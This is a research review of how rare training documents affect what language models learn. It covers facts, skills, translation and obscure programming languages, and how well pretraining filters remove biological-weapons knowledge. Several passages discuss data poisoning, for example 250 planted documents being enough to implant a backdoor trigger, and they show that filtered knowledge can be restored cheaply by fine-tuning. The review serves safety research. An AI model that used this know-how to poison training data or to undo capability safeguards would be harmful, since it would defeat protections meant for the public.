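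The 70-million-parameter model started learning biographies when each made up about one token in a million. If this threshold falls with model size at the measured exponent of 1.152, a rough estimate is one token in 13 million for a 600-million-parameter model and one in 440 million for a 13-billion-parameter model. The 250 planted documents made up about one token in 29,000 for the smaller of these models and one in 620,000 for the larger, which is hundreds of times the estimated thresholds.

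But 100 documents, which failed, would also have been far above them. So a shortage of capacity probably didn't determine the number needed. More likely, the model needed a minimum number of updates to learn the association. Souly and colleagues suspect something similar, because a model needed more planted examples when many shared a batch, which gave it fewer separate updates. The calculation is rough because it applies a line fitted to biographies to much larger models and a different kind of text.

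Both count and share could therefore set limits. A model needs enough exposures to learn something, and the material must be frequent enough in the corpus for a model of that size to store it. Count would set the limit for a single simple association in a fairly large model, while share would set it for hundreds of thousands of separate facts in a small one. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, enlarging a dataset beyond what a model could store similarly reduced the amount it memorized per example.

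The trigger phrase may also help because it is distinctive. Ordinary text hardly ever contains it, so few training updates directly counteract what the model has learned about it. A fact about a town is more open to interference, because the model also trains on other text about that town and similar towns. None of these experiments varied distinctiveness alone, so this explanation is a conjecture.

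Other data can even strengthen a rare association by providing contrast. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 archaic bird names with a distinguishing cue. The models adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of responses to that cue. When the training data also included 20,000 current bird names without the cue, that share rose to more than 70%.

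Share of the corpus is the natural measure for outcomes that don't depend on a single association. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's average performance on ordinary text worsens approximately as a power of the share of training data that is corrupted.

### When the exposures come

Enlarging a corpus also spreads the same exposures further apart, so the dilution experiments don't separate the effect of share from the effect of spacing. Huang and colleagues varied the spacing while holding the share constant, and found that long gaps alone make a rare task harder to learn.

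Timing can matter as much as the number of exposures. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models that saw all the inserted text in one quarter of training. The final model had not memorized the text when it came in the first quarter, but when it came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout training.

Bordt and colleagues inserted up to 144 copies of each test question early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model. After training on ordinary text for five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it had not seen. It kept some of its advantage when the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text.

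In a separate comparison, Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly through training had a larger effect than those that appeared mostly near the end. They placed copies at random and compared questions whose copies happened to fall early, late or evenly. Wei and colleagues put every copy in one quarter of training, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, though they seem to.

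### Training with less precise arithmetic

The number of exposures needed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic used in training. Developers increasingly train models with low-precision arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a few bits, to save time and energy. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) compared a common 16-bit format with two 4-bit formats by training small models on invented biographies that each appeared between 1 and 256 times. They measured how many more exposures the 4-bit models needed to match the 16-bit models' recall.

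With the same number of training tokens, models using NVFP4, a 4-bit format, needed 1.32 times as many exposures when trained only on biographies and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed into web text. Models using the coarser MXFP4 format needed 1.61 times as many on biographies alone. In the web-text experiment, models rarely learned facts with eight or fewer exposures and learned most of the others between about 10 and 100 exposures. At the 1.52 ratio, a fact that needed 30 exposures would need about 46.

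Some of this difference arises when the model answers rather than when it learns. When Lu and Zhang tested the NVFP4 models with 16-bit arithmetic, the multipliers fell to 1.26 and 1.30. When they kept the original test but compared models at the same validation loss instead of the same number of tokens, the multiplier was about 1.2.

Average loss barely reflected the problem. For the models trained only on biographies, it rose by just 0.5%, because half of the tokens that stated facts were about people who appeared 256 times, whom both models knew well. For facts seen one to four times, the loss rose by 0.67 to 0.85, a large increase. In the web-text experiment, the validation text contained none of the biographies, so loss on it couldn't measure recall of them.

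Lu and Zhang traced part of the increase in exposures needed to rounding errors in the gradients. These errors make the optimizer's steps smaller and noisier, so each exposure teaches the model less. Raising the learning rate to compensate for the smaller steps didn't reduce the number of exposures needed. An adapted version of a published NVFP4 training recipe removed 60% of the extra loss on biographies but only 42% of the increase in exposures needed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

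The main comparisons used models with about 40 million parameters and simulated 4-bit arithmetic, so the multipliers may differ for large models on real hardware. Still, two models with the same training data and almost the same loss can differ in how many rare facts they know, so how many examples are enough depends on the training method.

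## Do niche skills depend on rare examples in the way facts do?

A language model can learn an arbitrary fact only from text that states the fact or gives enough clues to infer it, but it can learn a skill from many loosely related documents, even if none contains the problem it later has to solve.

The difference affects how much a model has to store. Li points out that if a founding year could be any year from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits. A thousand unrelated founding years would then take about 9,000 bits, whereas a thousand sums need only the rule for addition.

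Most skills also involve some arbitrary facts. Translating from Sepedi requires knowing its vocabulary, and programming in an obscure language requires knowing its commands. The distinction between skills and facts is also unclear because, when a developer removes a fact from the training text, a model can sometimes infer it from the text that remains.

### Training without names

If facts and skills depend on different parts of the training text, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried this by using software to find the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text, and replacing each with a placeholder that stayed the same within a document. "Barack Obama was born in" might become "Person74 was born in". They left dates and numbers unchanged. They then trained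 pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on the original text and the other on the anonymized text.

These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest pair, with 3 billion parameters and 2.5 billion training tokens:

| Test | Original text | Anonymized text |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts), no context | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), no context | 39.7 | 1.9 |
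| LAMA, with context | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| SQuAD, with context | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.3 | 78.5 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions) | 65.0 | 69.7 |

Training on anonymized text almost eliminated factual recall, but the model could still answer questions about a passage and reason about everyday situations. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 65.8 after training on anonymized text and 64.4 after training on the original text.

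The main test of recall was partly unfair, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the questions, and no model could know where "Person74" was born. However, they report the same average score without context, 2.9%, when they left the names in. They also fine-tuned every model on each test's own training questions, so the scores measure what the models could do after that training. All the models were small and trained on at most 20 billion tokens.

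Recall fell steadily as the researchers replaced more names. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy without context was 34.1% with the original text, 20.9% with half of the detected names replaced, 9.0% with three-quarters replaced and 2.9% with all of them replaced. Accuracy fell much less, to 28.5%, when they continued training an ordinary model on anonymized text.

The experiment removed both common and rare names, so it shows that a model can have general skills without much factual knowledge. It doesn't show how much rare examples contribute to either. Some skills may need no facts about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on sequences generated by explicit algorithms improves certain kinds of algorithmic reasoning.

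### Which documents a model draws on

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examined which training documents influenced individual answers. The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of the line through two points. For each answer, the researchers used influence functions to estimate how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had changed the answer's probability, then ranked the documents by that estimate.

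The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematics problems, they contained the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

The influential documents for mathematics more often showed how to solve the problem. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Many of these documents recurred across problems, and only 20 were different, 7 with code and 13 with equations. More generally, a document that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the others by a similar amount, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such relationship.

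Individual documents also had less influence on mathematics answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. This suggests that a model could still learn the skill if any one document about slopes were missing from its training data, whereas it may need a few particular documents to learn a rare fact.

The sample of 2.5 billion tokens was only part of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on a few rare documents outside it to do mathematics. The sample would probably have missed such documents, and every document in it would then seem to have little influence. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found intermediate steps such as 7 − 4 = 3 in sampled documents that had little influence. It would also be odd if a model depended on rare documents to subtract small numbers.

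That reply works for arithmetic, which is one of the most common skills in any corpus, but it is less reassuring about niche skills. If only a handful of documents describe a laboratory procedure, a sample like this one would probably contain none of them. Estimates from influence functions can also differ from what happens when a model is retrained. The researchers checked their estimates by removing influential examples from fine-tuning data and retraining, which lowered accuracy more than removing random examples did, but they couldn't run the same check on pretraining data.

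### Translation from stray bilingual text

Some early models learned translation from text that nobody had included to teach it. OpenAI removed non-English pages from the training text of GPT-2, a model it released in 2019. About 10 megabytes of French, much of it quoted on English pages, remained in some 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 could translate French into English, though badly.

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) studied this kind of accident in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained on 780 billion tokens. They split the training text into documents or parts of documents. About 1.4% of these pieces combined English with any of 44 other languages. Only 0.34% included at least one sentence together with its translation, but these contained more than 30 million translated pairs. Every language had thousands of pairs, and the languages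 with the most text had over a million each.

To test whether the pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on samples of PaLM's data. They first removed the examples with translations, then all other bilingual examples, then everything else that their software identified as non-English. Each time they replaced what they removed, so the amount of training stayed the same. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches a human one.

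| Parameters | All data | No translations | No bilingual text | No non-English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 |

Examples with translations made up only 0.5% of the data, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. Removing the remaining bilingual text, which made up another 1%, had much less effect. A small share of the data therefore contributed disproportionately to this model's skill, but that share was still about 270,000 examples of 2,048 tokens each, or roughly 550 million tokens. This is far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a trigger phrase in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

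The larger model lost much less. It kept most of its score even when the researchers removed all text identified as non-English, but only for languages written in the Latin alphabet. They suggest that it made better use of similarities between languages and of foreign text their software had missed. But when translating out of English with five examples in the prompt, removing non-English text nearly halved the larger model's score for the same four languages, from 47.7 to 25.8 on a measure that compares sequences of characters.

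Model size may therefore have opposite effects on how much facts and skills depend on rare examples. A larger model is better at learning a rare fact from a few documents, so it would lose more knowledge if a developer removed them. For translation into English, a larger model could partly replace direct examples with weaker evidence from other text. Less of this evidence is available when a skill requires the model to produce thousands of arbitrary foreign words.

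### Common and rare versions of the same task

A model that had fully learned a procedure should apply it equally well to common and rare inputs, but early language models often didn't. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 with public training data, on multiplying pairs of small numbers. It compared problems whose first number was among the 10% most common in the training data with problems whose first number was among the 10% least common. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the common numbers. The gap was 17 points for addition, which the model did much better overall.

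These are correlations, and common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times, so they weren't rare by the standards of the long tail. The result is better evidence that GPT-J hadn't learned a general rule for multiplication than that it lacked rare examples.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared tasks that need the same procedure but differ in how often they appear online. One task was decoding a *shift cipher*, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, then the leading model, decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Of the remaining shifts, it reached 50% only on 13. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common in web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use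 13 to hide spoilers and jokes.

Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 formed a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, 33% of the time. It got none right when the rule was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The model may therefore have failed partly because it drifted towards more familiar text. In one case, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

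Training models to reason step by step removed much of the gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. The gap came back on harder versions of some tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Even where accuracy was equal, o1-preview sometimes wrote far more intermediate text for the rare version. So it had a procedure that worked on both versions, but the rare one could still be harder.

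Not every remaining failure comes from rarity. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a trial in which DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model, decoded a shift cipher but failed to encode a text with a shift of 3, one of the most common shifts. The model's intermediate steps were correct, but its final answer was wrong.

### Programming languages with few users

More recent models have to be tested on harder problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In each of five obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt, several attempts, and feedback from running the code. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on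 average.

These languages are rare. The code-hosting site GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 125 labelled Whitespace. But their inventors also deliberately made them hard to use. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change them one step at a time, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The low scores could come from this difficulty as much as from a lack of training examples.

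In a follow-up, one of the same models solved nearly all the problems without further training. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, used the same problems in four of the languages, but let models work as agents that could edit files and run code any number of times. GPT-5.4, which had solved no Whitespace problems in the first study, solved all 80 and averaged 99.7% across the four languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, and the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, averaged 11.3%.

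The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in Brainfuck, a rare language, rather than writing it directly. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for GPT-5.4, so the benefit came from having a familiar language to work in.

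Describing the strategy in words didn't help weaker agents much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description, but 64 when the researchers gave it Python tools for generating code. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rose only from 4 to 7. Being able to combine common skills therefore mattered more than practice in the rare language, but only the stronger agents could combine them without help.

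The artificial tasks of Huang and colleagues, which only larger models learned at low frequencies, are limited evidence about skills in practice because the models had no documentation for the tasks and no way to test their answers. Rare training examples are most likely to be decisive when a skill depends on arbitrary details that a model can neither look up nor discover by trial and error. This may be the case for a language with few speakers, which may lack anything like the manual and error-reporting software that a programming language usually has.

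### Rare items and learning from context

Rare items may also help a model learn a general skill without the model remembering the items. In *in-context learning*, a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Chan, Santoro and colleagues argue in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) that this ability arises partly because natural data is *bursty*, meaning that rare items appear in clusters. A minor poet's name hardly ever appears in a corpus, but it may appear a dozen times in the one article about the poet. A model can predict the later mentions better by looking back at the earlier ones than by relying on what it has stored in its parameters.

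Chan and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each training sequence had eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. In bursty sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times in the sequence, so the network could copy the label. In the others, it usually had to rely on labels learned earlier in training. To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters the network had never seen and gave them new labels.

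Networks learned from context better when more of their training sequences were bursty and when the number of character classes rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer. Both conditions were necessary. However, the same changes made networks worse at remembering labels. Some networks also lost the ability to learn from context as training went on.

The networks best combined the two abilities when class frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, close to that of words in many languages. They then remembered the common classes and used context for new ones. They never remembered the labels of the rare classes, scoring no better than chance on them. In this experiment, at least, rare items could shape a skill even though the network retained nothing specific about them. A memorization score for each item would not measure that contribution.

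*Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) applied the idea to models that process video, selecting training data that had bursts, a long tail, and items whose meaning varies with context. The original evidence comes from small networks and images of characters, so it doesn't establish how much a large language model's in-context learning depends on the long tail of its training data. Testing that would mean training language models on equal amounts of text with and without the rare, clustered items.

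## Do dangerous capabilities rest on rare documents?

Few public documents contain detailed expertise about weapons that could kill large numbers of people. If a language model can learn this expertise only from those documents, developers could prevent the capability by removing them from the training data, with little effect on the model's other capabilities.

A dangerous capability may rest only partly on rare documents. It can require specialist findings and methods, some of which only a few papers report. It also draws on general scientific competence, such as understanding ordinary biology or interpreting an experiment, which a model can learn from many textbooks and papers. Practical know-how matters too, such as recognising why a laboratory procedure has failed. People learn much of this by doing the work and may never write it down.

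Filtering can remove specialist knowledge, but removing general competence would make the model useless for legitimate science. Much practical know-how may be missing from the corpus even before filtering.

### Filtering biology out of a web corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main public test of this idea in language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion included more scientific papers and instructions.

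The study used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about subjects close to biological weapons, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The questions are meant to be harmless, so the test measures "proxy" knowledge.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a large language model processed 15,231 papers on the target subjects and extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a second check, 6,178 terms made up the blocklist, and the filter flagged any document with two or more of them. In the second stage, a small language model trained as a classifier scored how likely each flagged document was to be about the target subjects.

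The *strong filter* removed every flagged document without using the classifier, which cut 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The *weak filter* removed the same pretraining documents, but in the final stage it removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejected, which were 4.96% of the documents in that stage. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

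A known flaw of WMDP-Bio is that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions. In the first, they dropped the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In the second, they hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

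| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Proxy knowledge, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

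The strong filter reduced the model to guessing when the options were hidden, but the model kept more than half of its advantage over chance when they were shown. It may have learned from documents the filter missed, worked out some answers from other biology it knew, or found clues in the options that the stricter version hadn't removed. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain the lower scores, because practice on other such questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each.

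The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge either. It scored 43% on the version with options shown, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text. The filter was also unusually well matched to the test, because the papers used to build its blocklist came from a collection that included sources for the test questions. A developer trying to remove knowledge of a less carefully documented hazard might do worse.

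O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers about the target subjects. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge.

But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models had trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, that one such run would cost less than 100 dollars in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much training but argue that collecting suitable text would be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues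 (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that slow relearning doesn't by itself show that information is absent, because the speed also depends on how a model's parameters represent what it computes.

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus. They don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. To check, they tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning this model to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than fine-tuning an unfiltered one, and examples in the prompt got it to comply more easily. So some dangerous behaviour may not depend on rare documents.

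### How much harmless text went too

The strong filter removed about 34.5 million pretraining documents, most of them harmless. To help train the classifier, the researchers had a large language model label about 75,000 web documents flagged by the blocklist. The language model judged only 11% of them to be about the target subjects.

A much narrower filter gives a similar figure. It removed a document flagged by the blocklist only if the classifier scored it above 0.5. This removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about one-ninth of the 8.42% that the blocklist alone removed. The estimate isn't independent of the earlier one, since the classifier learned partly from the same labels. By either measure, the blocklist discarded roughly eight harmless documents for every relevant one.

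The researchers accepted this to miss as few relevant documents as possible. In their tests, the blocklist caught 98% of them. But its terms included "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", which appear in much ordinary medical writing.

The harmless documents seem to have contributed little to the proxy scores. When the researchers used the classifier in pretraining as well as in the final stage, some flagged documents went back into the corpus. The resulting model scored 35.3% with options shown and 25.7% with options hidden, close to the strong filter's results. The researchers also trained a model with the narrowest filter but left it out of this comparison, so it is unclear whether removing 0.94% of the documents would have been enough.

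That 0.94% is still nearly 4 million documents, so the target subjects are rare only as a share of the corpus. WMDP-Bio covers whole areas of virology and genetics, so the results don't show that a dangerous skill depends on a few irreplaceable documents. Documents on a particular method could be far rarer, but the experiment didn't test removing one method at a time.

### What developers have tried and disclosed

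Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples. With the filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. Its scores on prose, code and general knowledge didn't fall significantly.

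The effect is modest, and the model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. The researchers describe the model only as medium-sized and don't report how much text they removed.

The researchers struggled most to separate weapons-related text from ordinary chemistry and biology. An overly strict filter also lowered the model's scores on harmless questions in those two sciences. Choosing a classifier was hard as well, because they had no labelled documents and had to compare classifiers on text written by a language model.

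Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on the artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used a small fine-tuned model instead. When they added the instructed classifier as a second check, the filter no longer worked, and accuracy on the weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial ones. A classifier's score on test documents therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model will fail to learn.

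Developers have published little about whether they filter the training data of the models they release. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, mentions filtering harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had also hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o, but that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, Meta and Anthropic had made similar statements. None of the companies gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it, or how they checked the result.

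### Viral sequences and biological models

Developers of biological models have been more specific. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They allow a cleaner test because databases already label sequences by organism, while web pages have no reliable subject labels.

The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out sequences unique to viruses and those on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, call this kind of exclusion the default safeguard for such models.

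Others have relied on dangerous data being rare instead of excluding it. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model of viral genomes, describes the risk of misuse as low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. The paper argues that such a small share would have little influence on what the model learned.

An experiment by Maiwald and colleagues suggests that dangerous data can matter even when it makes up a small share of the training set. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without various groups of viral proteins. For the 650-million-parameter model, a narrow filter that removed proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the training sequences. A broad filter that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8%, about 42 times as many, but raised the model's loss on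 viral proteins only 1.6 times as much (by 0.161, compared with 0.102).

So a tiny part of the data had a disproportionate effect on this ability. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the researchers sampled test sequences from each group of viruses separately, which would give human viruses more weight in the test than in the training data. Most of the drop in performance also came from one family of viruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern with facts.

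Removing some viral families from the training data hardly affected the 650-million-parameter model's predictions for other families, and filtering barely changed the loss on non-viral proteins at any model size. In these models, the ability to make predictions about a viral family depended much more on data about that family than on general competence with proteins. This is close to what the hypothesis about rare documents predicts, although each model had only one training run.

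Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than 80 dollars in computing time, even for the largest model. Most of these sequences are public, so they are easier to collect than specialist text would be.

Evo 2's exclusions were also only partly effective. Black and colleagues found that fine-tuning on viral sequences restored some of the model's ability to make predictions about viruses it hadn't seen. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) report a similar recovery in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They also found that Evo 2's internal representations contained some useful information about the excluded viruses before fine-tuning.

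### What a model can look up or work out

A filtered model may not need to remember a fact if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. The models that Cohen and colleagues trained on anonymized text could do the same.

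O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find a document with a search tool, a person could too, so the model adds little. This is a reasonable answer when the difficult part is finding the document. It is weaker when the difficult part is understanding the document and applying it to a particular problem, because those abilities come from general competence, which the filter leaves in place. Filtering should therefore help most when the specialist text is hard to find or the model has no access to outside sources.

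A model might also infer a missing fact from hints scattered across the documents that remain. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document had named it. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

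The biological models give some idea of how far a model can infer beyond its training data. After fine-tuning on some species of virus, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of closely related species much better, but it improved much less, or not at all, on more distant relatives. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found little transfer between viral families. Both results suggest that a filter has to remove data on the target's close relatives as well as on the target itself.

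Models trained on text may be able to infer things further from their training data than models trained on biological sequences can. A textbook can state a general principle that covers many cases, and a capable model can reason from it step by step. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no training in extended reasoning, so their results can't rule out that a stronger model would work out some of what the filter removed.

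### Test scores and practical ability

None of these experiments measures the ability to cause harm. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, but carrying out a complicated project also requires planning, equipment, materials and the practical know-how that multiple-choice questions rarely test. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to biological risk.

A low score could therefore mislead in either direction. A model that fails questions about specialist papers might still help a beginner with ordinary laboratory problems, if those are what usually stop people. Or the missing specialist details might be essential, so that even a modest drop in the score could matter a great deal. Finding out which is true would require comparing what people can do with a filtered model and with an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

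Some developers already use broader tests. Wei, Che and colleagues note that OpenAI has tested its language models on long-form questions, on troubleshooting virology experiments from text and images, and on tacit knowledge. Researchers could run the same tests on a matched pair of models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. If the filtered model did worse at factual questions but just as well at troubleshooting, that would suggest that the practical part of the capability depends on common text.

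### Whether larger models need less

Larger models might compensate for missing documents by making better use of the rest, as Briakou and colleagues' larger model did when translating into English.

In the protein models, by contrast, filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more as model size increased, because unfiltered models improved faster with size than filtered ones. Maiwald and colleagues note that studies of language models with up to 5 billion parameters found the same trend. One of these studies, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removed individual tokens instead of whole documents.

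Larger models seem to lose more capability when rare documents are removed, as they do with rare facts. The translation result may differ because much related text remained in the corpus.

Filtered models can keep improving with size even as they fall further behind unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models ranked the effects of mutations by correlating the rankings with laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore got about 36% of the improvement, even though their training data contained no proteins labelled as viral.

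A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how capable the filtered model is, not how much capability the filter removed. A large filtered model could be more capable than a small unfiltered one that the developer already considered dangerous. The largest filtered language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion.

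## How complete must a filter be?

A filter can miss documents it should remove and remove documents it should keep. *Recall* is the share of target documents that the filter removes, and *precision* is the share of removed documents that are target documents. When target documents are rare, a filter that seems accurate can have low precision and still leave many of them in the corpus.

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents and 0.1% of them, or 1 million, are about the target subject. A filter with 95% recall removes 950,000 of these and leaves 50,000. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 999 million documents, it removes about 20 million harmless ones, or about 21 for every target document it removes. Its precision is only 4.5%. The same filter would have a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the documents were about the target subject, so test results can make a filter look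 much better than it is.

Audits of real web text also find low precision. In one audit sample reported in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a safety classifier gave 975 documents its most severe rating. A second check found that only 2.7% of them deserved that rating and 61% were benign. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets, source code and spam.

A filter that misses 50,000 documents works best on the rarest details and leaves much of the better-documented material. If it misses documents at random, a fact that appeared in 100 documents now appears in about five. On the curve that Kandpal and colleagues measured for BLOOM, that 20-fold reduction would lower accuracy by only about 13 percentage points. A fact that appeared in three documents has an 86% chance of disappearing. But real filters don't miss documents at random, and one that fails on an unusual format or language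 might leave a whole subtopic intact.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The material a filter targets often appears in documents about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from FineWeb-Edu while keeping related subjects such as biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show those. Their classifier labeled at least one token as medical in about 77% of documents. A separate classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

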